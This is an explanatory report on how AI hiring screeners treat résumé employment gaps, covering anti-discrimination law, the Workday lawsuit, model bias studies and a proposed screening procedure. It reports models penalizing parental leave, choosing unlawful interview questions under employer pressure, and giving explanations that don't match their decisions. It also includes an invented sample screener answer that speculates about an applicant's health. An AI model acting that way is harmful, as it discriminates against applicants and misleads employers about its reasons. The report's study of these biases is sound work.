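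Title VII counts discrimination over pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions as sex discrimination, so an employer that rejects a woman because her résumé mentions a break for childbirth may break the law. The years she then spends raising children do not have the same protection, although an employer can't treat mothers' childcare gaps more harshly than fathers'. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not have one hiring policy for women with young children and another for men with them. A screener that gives the same childcare gap a lower score under a woman's name than under a man's also treats mothers and fathers differently. Claims of this kind concern different treatment, so the dispute over disparate impact does not affect them.

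Since June 2023, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has required employers to accommodate applicants' and employees' limitations related to pregnancy and childbirth, but it does not regulate how a later employer judges a gap. In July 2026, the EEOC said it planned to revisit the act's regulations, among others, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act entitles many workers to unpaid leave, and its regulations forbid employers to count that leave against someone in hiring. But someone on leave still has a job, so the résumé usually shows no gap.

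### Bans on discrimination against the unemployed

A few places protect unemployed people directly. New Jersey and Oregon forbid job advertisements that exclude them, but these bans do not stop employers from rejecting them when they apply. Washington, DC, and New York City forbid employers from rejecting applicants because they are unemployed.

New York City's ban on discrimination against unemployed applicants, in force since 2013, comes closest to a law against gap penalties. It defines unemployment as having no job, being available for work and looking for it. Employers may consider unemployment only for a substantially job-related reason, though they may ask why an applicant left an earlier job. A filter that rejects everyone who has been out of work for six months would be hard to defend under this rule.

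But the ban covers only current unemployment. Pruitt was not looking for work while she nursed her father, and she now has a job, so the ban would not have protected her then and does not protect her now. A screener in New York could mark her down for the past gap without breaking this law. The city also forbids discrimination against caregivers, but that protection covers people who are providing care, and she no longer is.

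The study by Trzebiatowski and colleagues suggests that bans on discriminating against unemployed applicants help the long-term unemployed, but places that pass these bans may also differ in other ways that affect hiring.

### The Workday lawsuit

*Mobley v. Workday* may become the first major test of whether a gap can stand in for disability in hiring software. Workday sells recruitment software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. Other applicants have since joined him, and the suit now includes claims about race, sex, age and disability.

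The plaintiffs argue that software can discriminate without any data on protected traits. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* summarizes their theory that gaps may reflect disability or poor health, years of experience may stand in for age, and other data may reflect caring responsibilities. HR Dive reports that one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, bases her disability claim on asthma and her history of cancer.

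On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed Hughes's claim to proceed. According to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Hughes claims that Workday's software flags signs of disability, including gaps in employment history.

Workday objected that Hughes had added her theory about proxies without permission, and the judge ruled only that an earlier order had allowed the change, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The passages they quote from the complaint mention medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Treatment and recovery would often leave a gap, but the court has not decided whether Workday's software penalizes gaps or whether such a penalty would break the law.

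Workday denies wrongdoing and told reporters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This does not fully answer the plaintiffs' complaint that apparently neutral information can reveal those traits. Workday's statement and the plaintiffs' claim could both be true if the software treats continuous employment as a qualification.

The case also matters to companies that sell screening tools. Employers are normally responsible for hiring discrimination, but the court accepted that Workday could be liable as their agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In the June order, Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law for applicants outside the state, because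 Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

Evidence about how the software behaves may be hard to get. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated it and used the results. An employer that wants to know how a vendor's product treats gaps should therefore ask for test results before signing a contract, or run its own test.

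Judge Lin ruled in March that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal that question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The remaining claims can therefore continue before a higher court reviews the issue.

### New York City's audits and newer state rules

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers bias audits of automated hiring tools, since July 2023 (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have it independently audited each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, these ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

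The law doesn't cover résumé gaps. It doesn't require a test that changes the dates on a résumé, figures for disability or a minimum ratio. An employer could use a screener that halves the chances of people with gaps, publish a ratio of 0.89, as in the example, and comply fully. Averages can also hide differences between employers or jobs, as a Stanford study found on a deployed hiring platform.

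California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. They do not list résumé gaps as a proxy or set a threshold for the correlation. In a hypothetical pool with equal numbers of women and men, where 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, the correlation between sex and having a gap is only 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. An applicant might therefore struggle to show that a gap is a proxy for sex, but could still challenge a gap rule for its unequal effect. The regulations also make anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, which gives employers a reason to test.

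Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The law specifically forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, but has no equivalent rule for résumé gaps. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on disclosure and does not ban penalizing applicants for gaps.

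### The EU's hiring rules

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Gao and colleagues mention that such a system must be assessed against the Act's requirements and monitored continually. The developer must also check the system's training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses the system must keep its logs, tell applicants that it is being used and assign competent staff to oversee it.

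These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them. The Act has no rule on résumé gaps, but a developer that finds its training data penalizes them would have to consider whether the penalty could discriminate by sex, disability or another protected trait.

EU equality law already covers screeners, regardless of when the AI Act starts to apply. A neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one sex, or people with a disability, at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law sets no four-fifths threshold for that disadvantage. An employer that rejects everyone with a long gap because it wants up-to-date payroll skills has a legitimate aim, but would struggle to show that the rule is necessary when it could test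 those skills instead.

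## What tests of language models have found

Two published experiments have added employment gaps to résumés and measured how language models responded. Each found that at least one model penalized gaps, but neither shows how a screener bought in December 2026 will treat them, because the first tested models from 2023 and the published account of the second doesn't name its model. A third study had ten models judge whether people with gaps do their jobs as well as others, which is a different task from scoring their résumés.

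### A sentence about parental leave

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) started with 334 real résumés from people in information technology, teaching and construction. They made four versions of each, with names typical of white and Black men and women. To some versions they added a sentence saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave, caring for two children too young for nursery school. They then asked each model whether a résumé was appropriate for a particular field, to be answered "Yes" or "No".

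A résumé counted as qualified if it really came from that field, so a teacher's résumé was right for teaching and wrong for construction. The main measure was:

difference = | share of qualified résumés accepted without the sentence − share accepted with it |

The table gives this difference for women's résumés, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

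| Model | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (first version) | 5.8* | 6.4 | 15.2* |
| Claude 2 | 17.1* | 13.5* | 6.0 |
| Bard | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.8 | 5.8* | 5.3* |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The paper's appendix gives the size of each difference but not its direction. According to the main text, Claude was biased against women whose résumés included the leave sentence. In construction, the difference was 15.2 points, or about 34 of 224 résumés.

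The researchers also ran the first Claude and Google's Bard on all 24 fields in the collection. Claude's difference was significant in 19 of them, with a median of about nine points. The difference ranged from 0.9 points in human resources to 44 in the automobile trade. For accountants, the field nearest to Joanne Pruitt's payroll work, it was 1.3 points. Bard, which the researchers call the fairest model, was steady in the three main fields but had significant differences in eight of the 24, including 13 points in aviation. Without their direction, it is impossible to tell whether Bard penalized or favoured the leave.

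The sentence had an even larger effect on how often Claude accepted unqualified résumés, changing the rate by about 17 percentage points in IT, 34 in teaching and 33 in construction. Claude may have been easier to sway with an irrelevant sentence because it was bad at judging whether a résumé fit the job. It gave the right answer 68% of the time, compared with about 94% for Bard and GPT-3.5.

A penalty can also go undetected when the question is yes-or-no. If a model would rate a strong teacher 90 out of 100 without the sentence and 80 with it, the answer is "Yes" both times. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models on 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. Scores might have revealed more gap penalties too.

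#### The disagreement over GPT-3.5

The study's press release, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, 2023), describes ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as "consistently biased" on parental gaps, though less often than Claude. But the paper itself reports that among qualified applicants, GPT-3.5 showed bias only on political affiliation, and only for teaching jobs.

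The appendix mostly supports the paper. Adding the leave sentence changed GPT-3.5's acceptance rate across all résumés by 3.3 percentage points in IT, 0.6 in teaching and 3.1 in construction, and none of these changes was significant. Claude's acceptance rate changed by 18, 24 and 20 points, respectively.

The press release may be referring to unqualified résumés, since the paper mentions that GPT-3.5 showed a maternity leave bias on those. The overall acceptance rate could hide such a bias if a model rejected more of the qualified people and accepted more of the unqualified ones. But the study provides little evidence that GPT-3.5 rejected qualified parents because of their leave.

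#### Was it the gap?

The added sentence changes three things at once. The applicant now has a two-year gap, is the parent of two small children, and has disclosed a private family matter that many people would leave off a résumé. Veldanda and colleagues don't mention changing job dates, so some résumés may have listed a current job alongside the two years of leave.

Results for a second sentence in the same experiment suggest that the gap was not the main cause. This sentence disclosed that the applicant was pregnant and implied no time out of work, yet it affected Claude more than the leave sentence did in all 24 fields, with differences of 23 to 67 points among qualified applicants. It also changed GPT-3.5's overall acceptance rate by 23 to 32 points, whereas the leave sentence barely affected that model.

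Placing the leave sentence more strategically in the résumé roughly halved its effect on Claude's overall acceptance rate, to between 10 and 12 points. The leave was just as long in both versions, so some of the original penalty must have come from how it was presented.

The researchers looked for an explanation in Alpaca, a small open model whose inner workings they could inspect. They had it complete the statement that a résumé was unsuitable "because", using a technique that picks out words that are likely with the leave sentence and unlikely without it. Some completions included the objection that personal information about maternity leave was irrelevant and "could be seen as a liability". This fits the idea that disclosing the leave was what hurt the applicant, but the evidence is weak because Alpaca produced such completions only some of the time and the prompt had already declared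 the applicant unsuitable.

However, when the researchers added an equal-opportunity statement to the prompt, Claude's difference for pregnant applicants fell from 28–45 points to 2–5, while its difference for leave in construction fell only from 15.2 points to 14.3. The statement obviously applies to pregnancy but less obviously to two years out of work, so the remaining penalty for leave may have been a response to the gap itself.

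The experiment also had no version with a harmless extra sentence, which would have shown how much Claude's answers changed after any change to the résumé. Chen and Xiao found that small open models changed their verdict on which of two candidates was better in 29% to 46% of comparisons when only the presentation of the résumés changed. Some of those candidates were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score was enough to change the verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Its automatic tests for a bias towards longer résumés failed a quality check because the software could not lengthen a résumé without also adding information about the applicant.

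### Judging a summary instead of the résumé

Veldanda and colleagues also had each of the three main models summarize the résumés and then judge the summaries. This removed every significant difference among qualified applicants except Claude's penalty for pregnant applicants in teaching.

Many of the summaries left out the leave, which could explain why they showed little evidence of bias. GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 23% to 33% of its summaries for IT and 56% to 65% for teaching, depending on the applicant's name. Claude mentioned it in 28% to 39% for IT and 45% to 60% for teaching. But the researchers also found little evidence of bias in the summaries that kept the sensitive information. They suggest that a summary makes it easier for a model to focus on what is relevant.

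Another possible explanation is that a summary turns an odd personal statement into an ordinary phrase such as "two years of parental leave". The results from Alpaca fit this explanation. Alpaca couldn't process whole résumés, so the researchers gave it summaries written by GPT-3.5, with the original leave sentence added to them. Alpaca's decisions did differ significantly between applicants with and without the sentence. Shortening the text is therefore not enough to protect an applicant, at least with a weak model.

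The check on summaries that mentioned the leave also used far fewer résumés. Claude mentioned the leave in about 71 of 240 summaries of women's IT résumés, so a six-point penalty like the one it applied to full résumés would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

Summaries can also introduce problems. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes summaries whose evaluative wording varies with the applicant's name, which makes the resulting hiring decisions less stable. The instruction given to the model probably matters too. Veldanda and colleagues asked for a brief summary of the most important information for employment. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) used a prompt that asked for a summary of the résumé "and its suitability for the role", which invites the model to judge the applicant before scoring begins. If the model mentions a gap as a weakness in that summary, summarizing could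 make the penalty worse. Nobody appears to have tested this, or to have repeated the 2023 experiment on summaries with a current model.

### Unexplained gaps in the Illinois study

Shatakshi Bhatnagar, a master's student at the University of Illinois, ran the second experiment, which used unexplained gaps like Pruitt's. She had been working with a human resources consultancy on a résumé-matching tool built on a language model, and wondered what biases the model might have that nobody had looked for (Moone, 2026, *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening*).

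She and her classmates wrote 20 job descriptions covering business, security, data, software and marketing, and five résumés for each. One of the five was a baseline. The others had more polished language, universities and employers of higher or lower prestige, extra keywords from the job description, or an unexplained gap of one or two years.

The model gave significantly lower scores to the résumés with gaps and to those stuffed with keywords. Language and prestige made no significant difference. The keyword result suggests that the model did more than match words, because a simple text-similarity ranker would normally score an applicant higher for copying the advertisement.

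Bhatnagar's team presented the work at a systems engineering symposium in 2025. She called the penalty "strong" and consistent, but Moone gives no figure for it. With 20 job descriptions, even a small penalty could have been statistically significant if it was consistent. If the model scored the résumé with the gap lower in 15 of 20 pairs, the result would be significant at the 5% level on a sign test, even if the average loss was one point out of 100. The article also describes qualified candidates being eliminated before a person saw them, but the experiment it describes measured scores. Whether a lower score eliminates a candidate depends on the cut-off and the other applicants.

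The article doesn't explain how the students made the gaps. If they deleted or shortened a job, the résumé also lost a year or two of experience, and the model may have deducted points for that rather than for the gap. The article also doesn't say whether the gaps were past or current, which made a large difference to employers in the audit studies. Bhatnagar acknowledged that the dataset was very simple and that a larger one could have compared gaps of different lengths.

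The study is a warning that at least one recent model marked down unexplained gaps in a realistic screening tool, but because of these limits, it doesn't provide a number that applies to other products.

### Favourable opinions and unfavourable scores

Guey and colleagues gave ten models the statement that people with employment gaps do their jobs as well as people without them, and also the opposite statement. Each model responded to each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages, for a total of 720 responses per model. Another model sorted the responses into five categories, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers scored them on a scale from −2 to +2. In the table, positive numbers favour people with gaps.

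| Model | Agreed that they perform as well | Rejected the claim that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Mistral Large | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.01 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.21 | 1.27 |

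The average of the two columns favours people with gaps for all ten models. But the last three models only rejected the claim that people with gaps perform worse, without endorsing the statement that they perform as well. The researchers found a similar pattern in responses about women managers and older workers, where models were more likely to reject a claim against one group than to endorse the opposite claim.

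Even GPT-5.2's strong agreement is poor evidence of how it would score a résumé. The statement includes no job advertisement, dates or competing applicants, whereas a screening prompt gives the model a specific job and work history and requires a score that will be used to compare applicants. A model could agree in all 12 languages that people with gaps perform as well as anyone else and still score Pruitt's résumé 81 out of 100 without the gap and 78 with it. If the employer interviewed only applicants who scored above 80, she would miss the interview because of the gap.

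Even when explaining a particular decision, the four models that Roy and colleagues tested often gave reasons that didn't match it. A general opinion that a model gives without seeing any résumé is therefore an even weaker guide to its decisions. Human recruiters were similarly inconsistent, preferring carers to the unemployed only when they knew that researchers were watching.

The opinions have one practical use, which is to flag any model that disagrees with the first statement and agrees with the second. That combination would be an obvious cause for concern, and none of the ten models gave it.

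### Illness, prison and layoffs

No published test appears to have compared how language models score gaps caused by layoffs, illness, prison or caring for a parent. Pruitt's reason is therefore untested, as are most of the reasons that D'hert and colleagues compared in their study of human recruiters.

The closest evidence on illness concerns disability. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a résumé against the same résumé with disability-related achievements added, such as an award and a scholarship. They found that GPT-4 was biased against the version with the achievements. Like the leave sentence, the additions disclosed something personal, but they should also have made the applicant look stronger, which makes a penalty harder to justify.

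A later study compared real résumés from 209 disabled and 209 non-disabled candidates and found no significant difference in how GPT-4, Gemini and Claude rated the two groups. This result may be compatible with the earlier study's, because real applicants can leave a disability off their résumés. A gap left by treatment is harder to hide, and neither study isolated the effect of such a gap.

Commercial testing may overlook gaps as well. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed largely by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. Language models write the test résumés, and a separate model ranks them by how closely their text matches a job description. The team tried the method on 100 invented candidates, varying signs of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability, and changes in score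 stayed within the limits they had set. They did not vary gaps, so a ranker could pass this test for disability and still rank someone lower for a two-year gap spent in treatment.

### Why old results do not carry over

The penalty that Veldanda and colleagues found for qualified women changed between the first version of Claude and Claude 2, rising from 5.8 to 17.1 points in IT and falling from 15.2 to 6.0 in construction. An employer who checked only construction would have seen the penalty shrink and missed the increase in IT.

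Gao and colleagues followed bias over a longer period, but they tested race and sex rather than résumé gaps. Using 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they gave 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name. The models decided whether each candidate should advance to a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, but of the 12 later models tested for sex differences, ten favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Among GPT-3.5's successors at OpenAI, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and the later GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no racial difference.

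One model is too few to show that early models in general favoured white men. But the reversal within OpenAI's own products shows that a newer model's bias can run in the opposite direction from one measured in 2023. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) tracked 12 model versions, from the first Llama to GPT-4o, and found that some implicit biases persisted even as the models became steadily better at matching people to jobs.

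The two studies also had different results for GPT-3.5, in which Veldanda and colleagues detected no racial bias. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of real résumés, which differ in experience and skills. That explanation is weaker for the leave sentence, because the same résumés were tested with and without it. Sample size seems a better explanation. In IT, the earlier study had 240 résumés on each side of the comparison, so a two-point difference is about five résumés, far too few to distinguish from chance. The later study had 24,024 pairs. For the same reason, Bard's small differences in the three main fields don't prove that it ignored parental leave.

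These findings do not show whether gap penalties have grown or shrunk since 2023. Developers have had strong reasons to reduce bias by race and sex, which the law forbids and public tests often measure. Few tests measure gap penalties, so developers may have paid them less attention. Training that makes models more favourable to women might also help mothers with gaps, but no study has checked this.

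The most recent evidence that touches on family responsibilities comes from interview questions. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked each of 18 models to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, 50 of which the researchers had classed as unlawful under US federal rules. When the prompt contained only information about the job, no model's selection was more than 6.6% unlawful on average. When the researchers added a memo in which the employer's insurer demanded candidates without existing medical conditions, 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices were unlawful, compared with the 25% that random selection would give. The share was 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. A question about childcare arrangements was among the unlawful ones that models chose most often.

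Newer models did better in this test, though not uniformly. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's performance without pressure also did not reliably predict how much worse it would do when a memo pushed it towards unlawful questions. Résumé screening may be similar. A model that ignores Pruitt's gap under a neutral prompt could still penalize it once an employer adds a line asking for proof of commitment.

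## How a language-model screener should weigh an unusual work history

A language-model screener should count time away from work only when it affects a job requirement the employer has stated, such as a current licence or recent practice. Otherwise, a gap should not change the assessment, whether or not the applicant explains it. The two serious alternatives are to ignore gaps altogether and to weigh them by whatever they predict.

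### Three positions

#### Ignore gaps entirely

Ignoring gaps is the easiest rule to state and check, because changing the dates on a résumé should never change the result. The rule treats gaps caused by layoffs, illness and prison alike, so applicants don't have to explain them. Since there is little evidence that gaps predict poor work, an employer that ignores them probably loses little.

Some recruitment software already matches skills and experience to vacancies without considering time or continuity of employment. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) analyses one such system. It finds no way for an irregular career to count against an applicant in the matching itself, and argues that unusual careers give the system more to match. That is truer of someone who has changed occupation three times than of someone who has spent four years at home. A recruiter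 or client who reads the matched résumés can still object to a gap.

Some jobs require recent skills or a current licence. Software that ignores dates treats a skill last used in 2005 like one used last week, and it can't detect an expired licence.

#### Count time away only for a stated requirement

Under this rule, the screener checks whether the applicant meets each requirement of the job, and considers dates only if a requirement mentions them. If the job requires recent payroll experience, the screener checks for it in the same way whether an applicant spent three years managing a shop or at home. Applicants can also work to meet a requirement, such as by renewing a licence or taking a course, but they can't remove a gap from their past. The employer also has to write down what it thinks the job needs, which helps if it later has to justify the rule in court.

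An employer could abuse this by listing "five years of continuous employment" as a requirement. To prevent that, a requirement has to describe the work or the ability to do it, which continuous employment does not. Even a sincere demand for recent experience may exclude more women than men, so the employer needs a reason for the number of years.

#### Let the gap count for whatever it predicts

The first argument for this position is that ignoring part of the evidence may deny the job to another applicant who is the better candidate. The position also requires more proof than a list of requirements does. A requirement such as "payroll work within the past three years" may rest only on a manager's hunch, whereas the weight given to a gap would be estimated from performance data. That weight could be zero, or could even favour people with gaps, who did slightly better in the Minneapolis teaching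 data.

But few employers have the data this needs, and a language model working from a prompt has none of it. The model has text about how people regard gaps, including some research, but that research mostly measures how employers treat people. For example, Guey and colleagues cite a study by Stewart that linked interrupted work histories to pay up to 31% lower for returning mothers. Pay reflects employers' decisions as well as the quality of the work, so a model that treated this figure as evidence of ability would repeat the penalty it describes.

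### Three applicants

The table applies each position to three invented people. A nurse whose licence lapsed during three years out of work applies for a hospital job that requires a current one. A programmer returns to work after four years caring for a relative. An accounts assistant has been out of work for 14 months and gives no reason.

| Applicant | Ignore gaps | Count stated requirements only | Count what the gap predicts |
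|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Cannot start until she renews her licence | The same, plus any stated rule on recent practice | May lose points even after renewal |
| Programmer | Old skills count in full | Old skills count in full unless the employer set a time limit | Loses an unknown number of points |
| Accounts assistant | No effect | No effect unless the employer set a time limit | Loses points for the average of all possible reasons |

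The nurse's case shows that a screener that ignores gaps must still read dates, such as the expiry date on a licence. Once she renews her licence, a screener following either of the first two positions would treat her like any other licensed nurse, unless the hospital also requires recent time on a ward. Of the two, only the second position allows the screener to apply that rule.

Applying the third position to the programmer requires an estimate of how much skill they lost while away. At the two rates Dinerstein and colleagues estimated for Greek teachers, four years away would mean a loss of 16% or 53%, but neither rate comes from data on programmers. An employer would learn more from an hour-long coding task. If the job requires a tool that is only two years old, the employer can list it and assess whether the programmer knows it.

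The accounts assistant is the hardest case for anyone who wants gaps to count. People who have been out of work that long get called back less often, but callback rates measure employers' reactions, not job performance. The gap could be due to an office closing or a prison sentence. Deducting points for the average reason would be too harsh on most people, and the employer would still learn nothing about this applicant.

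The second position is the best of the three for a language-model screener. The third would be more attractive if a large employer had good performance data on people with gaps and found that gaps helped predict performance beyond what its tests already predicted. But the gain would probably be small, and the third position would disproportionately exclude women and people who have been ill.

### A procedure for reading the résumé

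#### Rebuild the timeline

A screener that doesn't penalize gaps still needs an accurate timeline to apply time limits and add up experience. Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) published detailed instructions for building one in *JobHop v2*, which used a language model to extract 355,315 careers from résumés held by the Flemish public employment service. If a résumé gives only a year, their prompt tells the model to record only the year and warns, "Do not invent months." It also tells the model to merge adjoining entries for the same job and to split an entry such as "2008, 2009 and 2015" into separate periods.

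The prompt replaces "present" with the date when the service captured the résumé. This matters to employers that search old applications. If someone uploaded a résumé in March 2024 and listed a current job, the résumé is evidence of that job only until March 2024. The screener should not record the time after that as a gap, because what the applicant did then is unknown.

A later step in the same project shows how a false gap can arise. To make dates uniform, the software converted them to quarters and assigned some incomplete dates to the first quarter of the year. This may do little harm in labour-market research, but a screener that did the same could record a job that ended in "2019" as ending by March. If the next job began that October, the person would appear to have been out of work for at least six months, though they may have left the first job in September.

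It is safer to keep the uncertainty and calculate two figures:

shortest gap = earliest possible start of the next job − latest possible end of the last job − 1 month

longest gap = latest possible start of the next job − earliest possible end of the last job − 1 month

If one job ended in "2023" and the next began in "2024", the gap is anywhere from 0 to 22 full months. Ordinary code should do this arithmetic after the model has copied out the dates. The code should also check that the model's output is usable. In the Flemish project, about one in eight first outputs was not in a valid format, and the software had to run the résumé again. Without that second attempt, a screener could lose applicants because of its own errors.

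#### List the requirements and look for evidence

Next, the employer has to turn the job advertisement into a list that the model can check. For example, the employer could replace "strong, recent payroll background", which leaves "strong" and "recent" open to interpretation, with "has run payroll for at least 100 people" and "has done payroll work in the past three years". The employer should also decide whether lacking a mandatory item leads to rejection, a further check or an exception. Roy and colleagues warn that if the employer leaves this open, how strict the requirement is will depend on how the model interprets it.

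The model then looks for evidence on each requirement separately, because an overall impression gives style too much influence. Chen and Xiao found that using the chat format a model was trained on helped several models identify the stronger candidates, but the models' decisions still changed with the presentation of the résumé. Chen and Xiao did not test whether separate judgments solve this problem, but separate judgments at least make it possible to see which one changed.

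A model using a checklist can still overlook a missing qualification. Roy and colleagues had four models mark qualifications as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added, but they were much worse at detecting that evidence for a required qualification had been removed. The best model detected 87% of these removals and the worst 26%.

Requiring a quotation for every finding makes such mistakes easier to catch. The summarizing prompt in *Bias in the Tails* requires every factual statement about an applicant's experience to be traceable to an entry in the résumé. In *CreateScore*, a separate project from that of Roy and colleagues, Roy (2026) went further by having software check that the quoted words appeared in the résumé. The project used a small language model to score 200 invented data science résumés against five criteria. The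 check flagged problems without changing the scores, and the small model's scores were still an average of 1.8 points out of 30 higher than those of a much larger model. A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant, so someone has to read a sample of the quotations.

The check skipped years of experience because no phrase in the résumé matches the total. Misread dates are most likely to affect this criterion, so a screener should show which jobs it counted and how many months it counted for each.

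#### Treat missing evidence as "not known"

An applicant whose résumé doesn't mention a licence may still have one. Roy argues that a screener in real use would need a "not-evaluable state distinct from a miss" and a policy for handling it. *CreateScore* had no such state because every invented résumé contained evidence on all five criteria.

The project also shows how easily software can count missing information against someone. If the years of experience were missing, the program classed the person as junior. In *CreateScore* this affected only which judgments went to the larger model, but a screener that scored seniority would mark the person down. An early version also changed any label it didn't recognize into a "miss". The corrected version records a software failure instead.

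There is a practical objection to "not known". Résumés rarely say what a person cannot do, so an employer that took every silence as an open question would have hundreds of questions to ask. But it only needs to ask when the answer could change the result. The software can calculate a range:

lowest score = points for requirements met

highest score = lowest score + points for requirements not known

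The *CreateScore* criteria gave 10 points for five years of experience and 5 for each of four skills. Someone who shows three of the skills, says they have never used the fourth and leaves out their job dates would score between 15 and 25. The employer should ask for the dates if the cut-off is 20, since they would decide the outcome, but needn't if it is 26, since the applicant would fall short anyway. Better still, the application form can ask everyone about the essential requirements, and the employer can then reasonably hold a blank answer against an applicant.

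#### Leave the reason for the gap alone

The screener should apply a time limit only if the employer stated one, and should measure it from the last time the applicant did the relevant work. It should not guess why someone was out of work, since a guess can be wrong and can create legal trouble for the employer.

An applicant who volunteers a private reason for a gap should not earn points for doing so. What she did during the gap can count if it bears on a job requirement. A programmer who maintained a charity's website while caring for her mother should get the same credit for that work as for similar work in a job. The caregiving should neither raise nor lower her programming score.

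#### Give reasons and pass unclear cases to a person

Each reason the screener gives should name a requirement and the evidence for the finding. An applicant or a recruiter can check a reason such as "No payroll work found after June 2023, and the job requires some since December 2023", but "Lacks recent experience" is too vague for them to dispute.

The employer also has to decide which cases go to a person. *CreateScore* suggests that it should not rely on the software's uncertainty to choose them. Its program calculated how uncertain each judgment was and sent the most uncertain to the larger model. The small model disagreed with the larger one on 16% of the judgments sent and 19% of those kept, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Other measures of uncertainty might do better, but Roy did not compare them.

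Fixed triggers for human review are easier to defend. A case should go to a recruiter if a mandatory requirement is marked "not known", if dates conflict, or if an uncertain date could fall on either side of a time limit. The recruiter should also see a random sample of the apparently clear cases, including rejections.

A human reviewer won't necessarily catch a model's mistakes. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. They say a reviewer needs the original evidence, a defined task and the authority to act on mistakes. It would also make sense for reviewers to read the evidence before they see the model's recommendation.

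### One résumé, assessed badly and well

Joanne Pruitt's payroll job has three requirements in this example: at least two years of running payroll for 100 or more people, some payroll work since December 2023, and experience with spreadsheets. Her résumé contains these entries:

> Bookkeeper, building firm, July 2025 to present. Keep accounts, pay suppliers and process weekly timesheets for site staff.
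>
> Payroll officer, hospital, March 2016 to June 2023. Ran monthly payroll for 900 staff. Built overtime reports in Excel.

An employer that asks only for a score and a short explanation might get something like this invented answer:

> Joanne has solid payroll experience, but her unexplained two-year gap raises concerns about her commitment and may point to health or family problems. Her skills are probably out of date, and bookkeeping is a step down from her last role. I score her 58 out of 100 and do not recommend her.

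This answer counts the gap against her twice, once as a lack of commitment and once as faded skills, and it speculates about her health. It mentions none of the three requirements. It also overlooks a legitimate question, which is how recent her payroll work is. A model reasoning this way might overlook the same question for the colleague who left to manage a shop, because he has no gap.

A better instruction could read as follows. The rule about months comes from the prompt by Johary and colleagues.

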